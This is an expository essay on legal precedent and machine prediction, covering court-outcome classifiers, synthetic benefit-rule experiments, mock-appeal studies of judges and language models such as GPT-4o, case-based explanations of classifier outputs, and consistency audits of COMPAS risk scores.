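Other researchers skip the factors and train a classifier to predict the outcome directly from the text. In October 2016, British newspapers and the BBC reported that computer scientists at University College London had built a program that predicted with 79 per cent accuracy whether the Strasbourg court would find a violation. Bench-Capon points out that the program read published judgments, which the court had written after making its decision. Its developers acknowledged this and had wanted to use the applications and briefs that the parties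 submit beforehand, but these were not available.

The court's account of the facts is a poor substitute for those documents. The court has already decided which facts matter, and may describe a long detention in more detail when it is about to rule the detention unlawful. A program can learn to pick up such signs without learning anything about detention law. The 79 per cent therefore shows that the text of a judgment contains clues to its outcome, but not how well the program would have predicted an applicant's chances before the court had written anything.

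In 2026, researchers were still working on the same yes-or-no question, using large language models. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) introduced a new collection of Strasbourg cases, with carefully selected examples of violations and non-violations, in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*. They examined techniques for identifying the reasons behind a model's prediction and, according to the paper's title, legal experts disagreed with the results. Accuracy also varies between articles of the Convention and levels of the court, and larger models trained on more judgments may not be enough to fix this.

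Some outcomes are easy to predict for reasons that have little to do with precedent. In recent work on the US Supreme Court, the most predictable cases were those decided in June, which people often consider the hardest of the term. This is probably because these cases tend to divide the justices along ideological lines, which a model can easily track.

### High scores without the right rules

With real rulings, it is hard to check whether a program has learned the law, because nobody can write down everything that determined the outcomes. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a rule and generating cases from it. Bench-Capon did this in 1993 with a fictional benefit that paid elderly people's expenses for visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A person qualified only if she met all six conditions:

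- She had reached pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men.
- She had paid at least four of her last five contributions.
- She was the patient's spouse.
- She was not absent from the UK.
- She did not have more than £3,000 in capital.
- She lived less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient was staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient was an out-patient.

Bench-Capon trained neural networks on records of 2,400 invented applicants. Each record contained the 12 facts needed to apply the rule and 52 irrelevant ones. The networks were about 99 per cent accurate on new applicants but had failed to learn the conditions about age and distance.

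In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software and got similar results. They also tested the two conditions separately. In the distance test, for example, every applicant met the other five conditions, so only the distance rule could decide the outcome. The networks scored about 50 per cent on this test, no better than guessing. They did little better on the test for age and sex, where refusing everyone would have scored 57.5 per cent.

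A network could be this accurate without learning these conditions because of its training data. Half the applicants qualified, and the rest failed 4.1 of the six conditions on average. Someone too young for the benefit had usually also missed contributions or had too much money. A program could therefore ignore two of the conditions and still classify almost 99 per cent of the applicants correctly.

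Steging and colleagues tried a remedy that Bench-Capon had also used, training new networks on data in which each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. A network that ignored any condition would then make mistakes. They also tried using many more examples. The table gives typical accuracies.

| Training data | Ordinary applicants | Refusals based on one condition | Age and sex test | Distance test |
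|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 cases with single failures | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 cases with single failures | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Choosing better training cases helped more than adding cases. Networks trained on 2,400 well-chosen cases did much better on the two separate conditions than networks trained on 50,000 ordinary ones. With 50,000 well-chosen cases, the networks also put the age limits correctly at 60 and 65. In the 1993 experiment, even the networks trained on single failures had put them at about 45 and 50.

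The second column of results is probably the most relevant to appeals. Steging and colleagues note that real offices typically refuse a benefit because the applicant fails a single condition, and these applicants have the most reason to argue. A network that was 99 per cent accurate on ordinary applicants was only 72 per cent accurate when the ineligible applicants each failed just one condition. When a network ignored a condition in these experiments, it awarded the benefit to people who didn't qualify. A refused applicant who complained that her neighbour got the benefit might therefore be pointing to one of the network's mistakes.

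Steging and colleagues also used a real rule, from two articles of the Dutch civil code, on when a person must compensate someone for damage. In their version, the person's act must have caused damage. The act must be unlawful, meaning it violated a right or a statutory duty without justification, or broke an unwritten rule of proper conduct. It must also be imputable to the person, through fault, by law or by common opinion. Finally, if the act violated a statutory duty, the statute must have been meant to prevent this kind of damage.

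Ten yes-or-no facts determine the outcome, so there are 1,024 possible cases, and in 112 of them the person has to pay. Networks trained on every possible case learned the rule perfectly or almost perfectly. Real courts never provide such complete data, so the researchers also trained networks on 500 examples that covered about 35 per cent of the possible cases. These networks were still 98 to 99 per cent accurate on an ordinary test.

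However, the networks had largely failed to learn that the act must be imputable to the person. They scored between 91 and 94 per cent on a test of this requirement alone, but a program that always ordered compensation would have scored 87.5 per cent, because the act was imputable in seven-eighths of the test cases. Steging and colleagues report that the network wrongly ordered compensation in 87.5 per cent of the cases where the act was not imputable. This does not quite fit the scores of 91 to 94 per cent, which imply an error rate of between half and three quarters in those cases. On either figure, a network that was at least 98 per cent accurate overall would have given a defendant with a complete legal defence roughly an even chance, at best, of a correct decision.

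A program's overall accuracy measures how often it agrees with known outcomes on a particular mix of cases. High accuracy is very weak evidence that the program applies a given legal requirement, especially if few cases in the mix depend on that requirement alone. A person contesting a decision usually needs to know about one requirement, so a test like the one Steging and colleagues designed would help her more than the overall accuracy. The test works on any classifier because it uses only inputs and outputs.

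Someone has to know the requirement to write the test. The researchers knew it because they had generated the cases from the rules. Steging, Renooij and colleagues have since published formal descriptions of two legal domains, with artificial datasets, for others to use in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*. Nobody has a complete list of the conditions under which American courts protect trade secrets, but a tester can check one settled point without it. For example, if a court ruled that a loan is not income, an auditor could give the grant agency's software pairs of applications that were identical except that a deposit was a loan in one and a wage in the other, and see whether the software ever treated them differently.

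## Do judges follow precedent as the models assume?

An auditor can test judges much as they would test a benefits program, by giving several judges the same case file, varying only the earlier ruling that comes with it, and seeing whether their decisions differ. The models of precedent imply that the decisions should sometimes differ, because once everyone accepts the facts, earlier rulings force some outcomes and leave others open. Real cases rarely allow such a test because they differ in many ways at once. Published opinions don't settle the question either, since they show how a judge justified a decision, which may not be how she reached it.

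### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) ran this test on 31 US federal judges, using a case adapted from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The tribunal's trial chamber had convicted Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's most senior officer, of aiding and abetting war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. In 2013 the appeals chamber reversed the conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he "specifically directed" his support towards the crimes. Another panel of the same chamber rejected that requirement a year later.

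The judges received the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal ruling, and had about an hour to decide whether to uphold or reverse the conviction. Half of them got a precedent that required specific direction, and the rest got one that did not. The researchers also replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants, whose behaviour after the war should not affect whether they aided crimes during it. Ante Horvat was a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković was a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse.

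The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but they upheld one defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's. Law professors who answered a survey expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but never mentioned the defendant's character.

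Spamann and Klöhn later gave the case to 91 students at elite US law schools and got the opposite result, which they report in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024). The students responded to the law and ignored the defendant's character.

Judges were more likely to uphold Horvat's conviction when the precedent pointed towards reversing it, but with only 31 judges, a few odd decisions could change this result. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, note that three judges voted to reverse but gave reasons that supported upholding the conviction. They also point out that remorse might be evidence of a defendant's state of mind at the time of the crimes, and that the precedent was persuasive, not binding. The last point matters most for the formal models, which describe what a precedent requires of a court that has to follow it. A judge who found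 this precedent unconvincing could depart from it without breaking any rule.

### Seven countries

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the experiment to 299 judges: 74 from Germany, 47 from China, 43 from France, 42 from India, 33 from Brazil, 31 from Argentina and 29 from the United States. Outside the United States, they added a third precedent, a disguised version of the tribunal's real decision in Perišić's case. That decision reversed a conviction on exactly the same facts, so judges had no factual difference by which to distinguish it. After ruling on the appeal, the judges also chose a prison sentence, having read an example that mentioned 10, 25 or 40 years.

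Across all seven countries, the effect of precedent was barely detectable. The estimated effect was smaller than that of the defendant's character or of the arbitrary number in the sentencing example, and the data ruled out an effect much larger than either of those. Judges from common-law countries did not differ as a group from judges in civil-law countries in how they used the documents or in the reasons they wrote.

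The Chinese judges were an exception. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) found in *Precedent and Chinese Judges* that 60 per cent of those who read the precedent with identical facts reversed the conviction, compared with 14 and 18 per cent of those who read the other two precedents. China's highest court forbids judges to cite past decisions, apart from a small official selection, and only 29 per cent of the participants mentioned the precedent in their reasons. Yet the participants spent more than three times as long reading the precedent as reading the statute.

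The Chinese judges belong to the same seven-country sample, so this is not an independent replication, and one group in seven may stand out partly by chance. But the difference was highly significant, and it appeared in a case that matches an earlier one on every fact, which is where the formal models' claim is firmest. The US judges never saw that precedent, so their results are little evidence of how they would treat such a match.

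Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that judges use precedents they hear about. In *A Randomized Field Experiment on Wikipedia's Influence on Judges' Legal Reasoning* (2022), law students wrote Wikipedia articles about decided cases. The articles led judges to cite those cases more often and influenced the wording of their judgments. However, the increase in citations does not show that the articles changed who won any case, and Wikipedia is not an authority under the doctrine of precedent.

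### A road accident

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges a dispute closer to most judges' daily work than an international war-crimes appeal. A woman suffered severe injuries in a car her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

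Which state's law applied depended on where the judge was supposedly sitting. Wyoming courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The judges could read two precedents in which South Dakota's highest court had chosen the law of the state where both parties lived. The researchers put the accident in one state and both parties' homes in the other, and swapped the states for some of the judges. They also varied which party deserved more sympathy.

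Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law mattered, and this time no effect of sympathy. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, set out the answers:

| Where the judge was sitting | Answer the researchers treated as correct | Judges who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska law | 7 of 8 |
| Wyoming | Kansas law | 3 of 5 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska law | 16 of 25 |
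| South Dakota | Kansas law | 6 of 23 |

Overall, 52 per cent of the judges gave the expected answer, about the same as chance. They gave it least often when South Dakota's test led to Kansas law, which capped damages. Posner and Saran suspect that many judges wanted to compensate a badly injured woman in full, and that a vague test gave them more room to do so. The groups are too small to confirm this.

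The judges' written reasons suggest that many of the other answers came from a factual mistake. The driver had moved to another state after the accident. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who gave the unexpected answer, 14 wrote that the two parties lived in different states, although the test depends on where they lived when the accident happened. Some of these judges may have followed the precedents faithfully despite this mistake.

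Posner and Saran also doubt that every unexpected answer was a mistake, because South Dakota's test lets a court consider more than where people live. One judge chose Kansas because the plaintiff was treated there and the driver had rented the car there. The reason model allows this sort of distinction, provided the earlier cases lacked those facts.

Holste and Spamann (2023), in a review of the research titled *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, found few experiments that had directly tested the law's effect on judges' decisions. Those few found the effect "puzzlingly weak". These experiments concern questions on which both sides have a respectable argument. Spamann and colleagues accept that the law's effect seems beyond doubt in many other situations. The results therefore don't suggest that judges would ignore an expired deadline or a plain statutory age limit.

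### The same cases for a language model

For *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave the war-crimes appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 times for each combination of precedent and defendant. The trial judgment and the precedent were too long for the model, so it worked from its own summaries of them. The table shows the approximate percentage of decisions in each group that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran report.

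| Who decided | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports reversal | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |
| Students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |

In these figures, the judges' gap between the two defendants is 37 points, compared with 45 in the original paper. GPT-4o and the judges disagreed most when the precedent supported convicting Horvat, the sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld his conviction in all 25 runs, while only about 40 per cent of the judges did. The runs show how consistently one model behaves, so they are not equivalent to 100 independent judges.

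GPT-4o also cited the precedent in 99 per cent of its explanations, compared with 61 per cent for the judges. Instructions did little to make it decide as the judges had. When Posner and Saran told it to adopt legal realism, the view that judges respond to policy and morality as well as to rules, it still upheld Horvat's conviction and added policy arguments for doing so. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should too, the precedent stopped affecting its decisions, and sympathy still had no effect.

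Posner and Saran repeated the test 14 times with other models and settings, and in 12 of these runs the decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Some newer models did respond to the defendant's character. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o's summaries had removed the relevant details. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their description of the materials, in which those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs. GPT-4o received both in full.

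Posner and Saran report in *Silicon Formalism* that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each gave the expected answer in all 200 runs of the road-accident case. The older GPT-4.1 was right half the time. It was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming, because it chose the law of the parties' home state every time, whatever the local courts required. If the researchers had tested it only on South Dakota cases, it would have seemed to follow precedent perfectly.

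### Which was closer to the formal models?

In these two cases, the better language models behaved more like the formal models than the judges did. The language models' decisions changed with the law and mostly stayed the same when an irrelevant fact changed. A formal model's decisions stay the same by design, because a fact such as remorse cannot affect them if the analyst leaves it off the list of factors.

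The likeness is limited, since GPT-4o still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when its precedent pointed the other way, and the students' decisions shifted more with the precedent than GPT-4o's did. The road-accident case also involves little of what the formal models were built to explain. Once the decision-maker has identified the local test and the parties' homes, the expected answer follows without any ranking of competing factors. GPT-5 did have to deal with a Hawaiian case that the defendant cited, and in one opinion it called the case distinguishable.

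Posner and Saran argue in *Judge AI* that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like a student. They think experienced judges may be right to depart from a rule when it would produce a bad result. This argument is serious for the damages cap, where a judge could openly defend full compensation. It is much weaker for the war-crimes appeal, where no judge defended treating a remorseful Croat better than an unrepentant Serb on a question about the meaning of aiding and abetting. Students may also just be good at an exercise that resembles a law exam.

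### Different officials, different answers

The experiments also show how much judges' decisions can vary on the same case file. Thirteen of the South Dakota judges received identical papers, in which the accident happened in Kansas and the plaintiff was sympathetic. Six chose Kansas law and seven chose Nebraska law, and the choice made a difference of $500,000 to the plaintiff.

Something similar can be measured in real courts when they assign cases to judges at random, as Spamann and colleagues note of US immigration judges. Suppose one judge grants 30 per cent of asylum claims and another, drawing from the same pool, grants 50 per cent. At least a fifth of the claims would have come out differently before the other judge. The share could be much higher, because the judges may also disagree in opposite directions on other claims, which cancels out in their grant rates. The comparison does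 not show which claimants were unlucky or which judge was right.

Criminal sentences vary too. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that every language model it tested stayed closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The paper treats this as a sign of accuracy, but it is better evidence that the judges' sentences varied. An average can be wrong, and a system that always imposed the average sentence would score perfectly on this measure.

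Bail decisions in New York show how officials can diverge because they consider different factors. State law requires judges to consider only whether a defendant is likely to flee, but according to Posner and Saran, many also consider public safety and the seriousness of the crime. Two defendants who pose the same flight risk can therefore get different decisions, and the legally permitted factors would not explain why.

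Van Woerkom's 2025 thesis on a fortiori reasoning proposed using Pennsylvania bail data to measure how consistent judges are. The result model's pairwise test suits this well because, unlike a comparison of overall rates, it would identify which two decisions conflict. Two decisions that appear to conflict might still be consistent if the judge knew something that isn't in the data.

### Standards and habits

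A defender of the formal models can reply that none of this refutes them, because they set a standard for decisions and do not predict that judges will meet it or describe how judges think. By that standard, the thirteen South Dakota judges, who split six to seven, cannot all have decided consistently, and it is useful to have a standard for identifying such inconsistency.

This is a good reply, but it makes the models less useful for predicting what a court will do. It also means that a theory has to treat conflicting precedents as normal, since judges who decide the same case both ways will add many of them to a case base.

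The hidden influence of sympathy is less damaging than it looks, because holding officials to their written reasons can protect people from motives the officials left out. Suppose a court frees Horvat because the judges like him, but writes that the prosecution failed to prove specific direction. Under the reason model, Vuković can rely on that ruling if the prosecution's case against him has the same gap. To distinguish his case by his lack of remorse, the court would have to say so publicly and defend that as a legal reason.

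For this to work, Vuković needs three things that the models assume. The facts must be settled, as they were in the mock appeal, where both sides had agreed on them in advance. People must also agree on which factors those facts amount to, but 14 federal judges could not correctly say whether two people lived in the same state. The earlier court must also have published a reason. Most of the Chinese judges left the precedent out of their reasons, so a later litigant would not have known that it mattered. An office that approves a grant automatically may give no reason at all.

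## Can a machine's past decisions be treated as precedents?

The reason model cannot be applied to software that gives no reasons for its decisions. The result model requires only the facts of each past case, the outcome, and which side each fact favours. Records of automated decisions usually contain the facts and outcomes, and there are two places to look for them.

A machine's precedents can be found in its training data or in its own past outputs. Each labelled training example has features and a known outcome, much like a decided case that an analyst has reduced to factors. A classifier that extends these examples to a new applicant loosely resembles a court following precedent. Past outputs can also form a case base. If the grant agency's software has decided ten million applications, anyone with access to those decisions can check whether they contradict each other. Researchers have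 mainly used training examples to argue for individual outputs and past outputs to audit a whole system. The Dutch police already use a related model to help classify suspicious web shops.

### Defending an output by citing an example

Prakken and Ratsma, in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, adapt HYPO's style of argument to explain a classifier's decisions. They assume that nobody can usefully inspect the classifier, perhaps because it is a trade secret. Their method needs only the training data, the classifier's output for the new case, and knowledge of which outcome each feature favours. HYPO generated arguments for both sides of an undecided case, whereas this method searches for an argument that supports the outcome the classifier has already produced.

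The argument is a dialogue between an imaginary proponent and opponent. The proponent cites a training example with the same outcome as the new case. It must be one of the closest available, meaning that no other example with that outcome differs from the new case in only some of the same ways. As in CATO, a difference counts only if it makes the new case weaker than the one cited. The opponent can point out these weaknesses or cite a counterexample with the opposite outcome. The proponent replies that the new case's strengths compensate for its weaknesses. Anyone who accepts this can rewrite the cited example with the new case's weaker values and leave its outcome unchanged. The rewritten example then forces the outcome of the new case, which also answers the counterexample.

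One illustration uses data about a telephone company's customers. The classifier predicts that a customer will stay with the company, and the proponent cites an earlier customer who stayed. The opponent objects that the new customer joined three months later and has paid $21 less in total, both of which point towards leaving. The proponent answers that the new customer pays $7 less a month, pays by automatic bank transfer instead of posting cheques, shares the membership with a partner, and is a man, while the earlier customer was a woman. The precedent supports the prediction if these four strengths outweigh the two weaknesses.

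This gives a person something definite to dispute. If the decision were about a loan, a woman might object that the lender should not count being a man as a strength at all. Her objection would defeat the argument, but it might not apply to the classifier, which may ignore sex altogether. The method counts being a man as a strength because men in the training data were more likely to stay. Prakken and Ratsma say explicitly that their method shows how someone could justify an output from the data, and that this justification may have nothing to do with how the classifier computed it.

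The method also makes a defence too easy to find. Prakken and Ratsma prove that the proponent can always win if the data contain a citable example with the right outcome and the compensation rules supply an answer to every difference. Their experiments allowed any strength to compensate for any weakness. The proponent may even dismiss a weakness without naming a strength that offsets it. The proponent still wins when the examples force the opposite outcome, although the dialogue then shows that accepting the proponent's outcome means contradicting the precedents. Producing such a defence therefore does not by itself justify an office's decision. The defence is useful because it lists the assumptions that a reader has to accept. An office could restrict these assumptions in advance, for example with a hierarchy of factors like CATO's.

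Prakken and Ratsma tried the method on records of 7,032 telephone customers, 8,124 mushrooms and 500 applicants for graduate study, all of which appear to be largely artificial. They treated each record in turn as the new case and the others as precedents. In more than 90 per cent of the cases in each collection, some precedent already forced the outcome, so the two sides had no differences to discuss. The average case also had between 77 and 106 equally close precedents, depending on the collection, so an office could pick whichever made its decision look most reasonable.

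They then used real classifiers, which sometimes made mistakes. Among the telephone customers, an example forced the predicted outcome for 97 per cent of the correct predictions and 94 per cent of the incorrect ones, so a customer with a wrong prediction would nearly always have seen a precedent that seemed conclusive. Among the applicants, the figures were 95 and 69 per cent, which is better, but most of the wrong predictions still had a seemingly conclusive precedent.

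This can happen because examples often force both outcomes at once. The table shows an applicant whom a classifier might admit, with each score rescaled to between 0 and 1.

| | New applicant | Someone the university admitted | Someone the university refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate entrance test | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| English test | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Rating of previous university | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
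| Statement of purpose | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Letters of recommendation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Grades | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

None of the three had research experience. The new applicant is at least as strong as the successful one on every line, and weaker than the unsuccessful one on every line where they differ. An explanation that cited only one of these precedents would be misleading. Prakken and Ratsma think it would help to tell users when precedents conflict, because the best classifier for the telephone data was also less accurate on such cases. It scored 0.72 on them and 0.89 on the rest, where 1 is perfect.

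Prakken and Ratsma did not test their explanations on people. They mention an earlier experiment by other researchers in which people found explanations based on similar cases less just than other kinds. They suggest that this may be because people understood them better.

### Do classifiers use precedents as judges do?

If a citation only shows how someone could defend an output, it would also be useful to know which past cases shaped that output. In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024), Valvoda and Cotterell investigated this for classifiers that read the facts of a case at the European Court of Human Rights and predict which rights the court will find a state has violated. The direct way to measure a training case's effect is to delete it, retrain the classifier and see what changes, but with more than 8,000 training cases, this would have meant retraining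 thousands of times. They instead used *influence functions*, which estimate how the error on a new case would change if one training case counted slightly more.

Valvoda and Cotterell then compared each classifier's influential cases with the court's precedents. They called a precedent "applied" if it had the same outcome as the new case, and "distinguished" if it had a different one. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The highest value for any type of precedent was 0.18, for applied precedents in which the court had found a violation. For distinguished precedents, the values were between −0.03 and 0.02. Better prediction did not bring closer agreement with the court. The most accurate of the four classifiers had an overall correlation of 0.085, and the least accurate had 0.137.

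The figure of 0.18 comes from a broad definition of precedent, which includes every past case where applicants had complained under the same articles of the Convention. For the cases that judges actually cited, the highest correlation was only 0.013. This does not necessarily mean there was no agreement, because the measure gives low scores when citations are rare. If a judge cites three cases out of 8,000, a classifier that ranked those three at the top would still score only about 0.03. But rarity cannot explain why two of the classifiers had negative correlations for distinguished precedents. Valvoda and Cotterell conclude that the classifiers struggled with distinguishing.

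All four classifiers were built on BERT, a small language model much older than those in use today, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They still illustrate the danger in the previous method, because an office that defended one of these predictions by distinguishing an awkward precedent would probably have been describing something the classifier never did.

### Counting contradictions

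Auditing a system's outputs avoids this difficulty, because the auditor compares decisions with each other and does not need to know how the system reached them. Van Woerkom applies the result model to each decision in a collection and asks whether any other decision forces the opposite outcome. For a system that rates people as high or low risk, the percentage of consistent decisions is

100 × (1 − (a + b) / n),

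where n is the number of decisions, a is the number of low ratings that some high rating contradicts, and b is the number of high ratings that some low rating contradicts.

He illustrates this with six people. Risk is assumed to rise with the number of prior offences and to fall with age.

| Person | Age | Prior offences | Rating | Contradicted by | Landmark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1 | Low | Nobody | Yes |
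| B | 35 | 5 | Low | F | Yes |
| C | 45 | 4 | Low | Nobody | No, follows from B |
| D | 30 | 2 | High | Nobody | Yes |
| E | 35 | 7 | High | Nobody | No, follows from F |
| F | 40 | 3 | High | B | Yes |

B is younger than F and has more prior offences, so if F is a high risk, B must be too, yet B's rating is low. The comparison also conflicts with F's high rating, because if B is a low risk, F must be too. So a and b are both 1, and four of the six decisions, or 67 per cent, are consistent.

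The last column shows which cases are landmarks, meaning that no other case in the collection forces their outcome. C is older than B and has fewer prior offences, so B's low rating forces C's. Similarly, F's high rating forces E's. Van Woerkom proves that the landmarks alone force the same outcomes as the whole collection, which can save an auditor a lot of reading.

The six decisions leave some people's ratings open and require conflicting ratings for others. A 45-year-old with seven prior offences is older than anyone rated high risk and has more offences than anyone rated low risk, so none of the decisions determines the rating. A 38-year-old with four prior offences must be rated high risk because of F and low risk because of B.

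One strange decision can lower the percentage a lot. Suppose the office also gives a high rating to a 60-year-old with no prior offences. Everyone else in the table is younger and has a longer record, so this decision contradicts all three low ratings. Only D and E remain consistent, and the percentage falls from 67 to 29. The percentage excludes every decision involved in a contradiction, and there may be many more of these than wrong decisions. Prakken and Ratsma therefore also report how many records they had to remove to eliminate every contradiction. Fewer than half of the telephone records were consistent, but removing the most inconsistent 11 per cent was enough.

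### Reoffending is not a decision

Van Woerkom's main data concern COMPAS, a commercial program that US authorities use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused the program of racial bias and published records from Broward County, Florida. Other researchers have since found significant problems with ProPublica's analysis, but its data are still widely used. The data include the program's risk scores and whether each person was arrested and jailed for a new offence within two years.

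Van Woerkom first ignored the scores and treated what people did as the outcome. He described each person by age, sex, seriousness of the charge, days in jail, days in custody and number of prior offences. He then repeated the test with only age and prior offences. Finally, he kept these two features but replaced the real outcomes with ratings from a simple rule. Each version leaves out duplicate records, so the number of cases differs between versions.

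| Features | Outcome | Cases | Landmarks | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | Whether the person reoffended | 5,873 | 88 | 8.1% |
| Age and prior offences | Whether the person reoffended | 1,342 | 12 | 4.2% |
| Age and prior offences | Rating under the simple rule | 907 | 6 | 100% |

In the first row, only 473 of the 5,873 cases were consistent, and two cases accounted for much of the inconsistency. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 prior offences and 70 days in jail on a felony charge, who did not reoffend. Treating his case as a precedent implies that no one who looked less risky would reoffend, but 1,765 such people did. The other was a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences, charged with a misdemeanour, who did reoffend. Her case contradicts those of 2,296 people who looked riskier but did not reoffend.

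Nothing is wrong with these records. The woman's offence did not commit anybody else to offending, because people do not look up what similar people did and then do the same. But an official who rates her as a high risk is making a judgment about her age and record, and would have trouble explaining why a younger woman with a longer record was a low risk.

The simple rule predicts that a person will reoffend if they are aged 18 to 20, if they are 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if they have more than three at any age. Other researchers had extracted it from the COMPAS data with an algorithm, and van Woerkom dropped a condition about sex. Its perfect score was guaranteed, since the rule never predicts a worse outcome for an older person with a shorter record than for a younger person with a longer one. The comparison is still useful because the people in the second and third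 rows are described in the same way, and only the source of the outcomes differs.

Someone who has never seen the rule can also work out most of it from the landmarks. Two of the six are low ratings, for a 21-year-old with one prior offence and a 24-year-old with three. The others are high ratings, for a 20-year-old with none, a 23-year-old with two, a 68-year-old with four and a 75-year-old with five. Together they settle every case except those of some elderly people, such as a 70-year-old with four prior offences. An outsider who could obtain a few thousand of a secret system's decisions might use landmarks in this way to find the boundaries between its outcomes.

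The distinction between behaviour and decisions also matters for explanations. If a bank's training data record which borrowers defaulted, an earlier default is evidence about risk. Calling it a precedent gives it an authority it lacks, because nobody decided it. Training data that record what loan officers approved are closer to a case base, though they also preserve the officers' mistakes.

### Scores that cannot contradict each other

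Van Woerkom next audited COMPAS's own risk scores. These take many values, so he used a version of the result model in which each past score sets limits on other people's scores. If someone scored 7, anybody who looks at least as risky on every input must score at least 7, and anybody who looks no riskier on any input must score at most 7. A score outside these limits is inconsistent.

The company behind COMPAS, now called Equivant, has said that its risk scores come from regression models. For a large family of such models, known as generalized linear models, van Woerkom proves that every score must be consistent. A model in this family multiplies each input x by a fixed weight β, adds up the results, and passes the total through a function m:

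score = m(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ).

The function m may bend the scale, for instance to turn any total into a probability between 0 and 1, but here it never turns a higher total into a lower score. An input with a positive weight, such as prior offences, raises the score. An input with a negative weight, such as age, lowers it. The proof takes three steps:

1. Suppose person B looks at least as risky as person A on every input. On inputs with positive weights, B's value is at least as high as A's, and on inputs with negative weights it is at least as low. Either way, weight times value is at least as large for B as for A.
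2. Adding these products up, B's total is at least as large as A's.
3. Since m never reverses the order of two totals, B's score is at least as high as A's.

So no pair of scores can conflict. If m always reverses the order instead, the same proof works with the score's direction reversed.

An auditor could use this result to check a company's claim without seeing its code. If the scores contradict each other, no model of this kind produced them from those inputs, assuming the auditor knows whether each input raises or lowers the score. Consistent scores would not confirm the claim, because many other systems also produce them. The test also can't detect every nonlinear effect. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues have argued that COMPAS scores do not depend linearly on age, which Equivant disputes. A nonlinear effect of age would still pass the audit as long as being older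 never raised the score.

Van Woerkom applied the test to about 12,000 assessments, using a fuller version of the data that Rudin's team had assembled from court records. He examined scores for general reoffending, violent reoffending and failure to appear in court. For all three types, the proportion of consistent scores was 0 per cent.

He thinks the most likely explanation is that the data lack some of the inputs COMPAS used, so he does not conclude that it assigns scores at random. The general reoffending score, for example, takes drug problems into account, but the data do not record them. Suppose a 25-year-old and a 20-year-old each have three prior offences, and the older one scores 7 while the younger one scores 3. The scores seem to contradict each other if the younger person is no better placed on any other recorded feature. But they may be compatible if the older person has a serious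 drug problem and the younger one a mild one.

Two features of the test probably made the result more extreme. The raw scores are decimals, so a difference of 0.01 in the wrong direction is enough for a contradiction. One outlier can also contradict many other cases, as the six-person example showed. Rudin's team had found many people in these data with long criminal records and low scores, and van Woerkom suspects that they may account for much of the inconsistency. We cannot tell from the audit whether those scores were errors or reflected unrecorded facts. A result of 0 per cent is therefore a good reason to demand the missing inputs, but only weak evidence that the program treats people arbitrarily.

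### The hidden norm groups

COMPAS normally shows officials a score from 1 to 10 instead of the raw score. It calculates this by comparing each person's raw score with those of a *norm group*, a sample meant to represent the people the agency deals with. A score of 6, for example, means that the raw score is higher than those of about half the group. The program labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. It also recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, based mainly on the risk scores.

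Replacing exact values with ranges in this way is called *binning*. Van Woerkom proves that binning the inputs to a decision can never make the decisions more consistent. Every existing conflict remains, because someone who was at least as risky as another person on the exact values is still at least as risky on the ranges. Binning can also create conflicts by hiding differences that could have justified different treatment. Suppose an office gives a high rating to a 20-year-old with one prior offence and a low rating to a 24-year-old with two. These ratings are compatible, because the second person's greater age can justify the lower rating despite the longer record. If the office records both people only as "18 to 24", they look the same age, and the one with more prior offences has the lower rating, so the ratings conflict.

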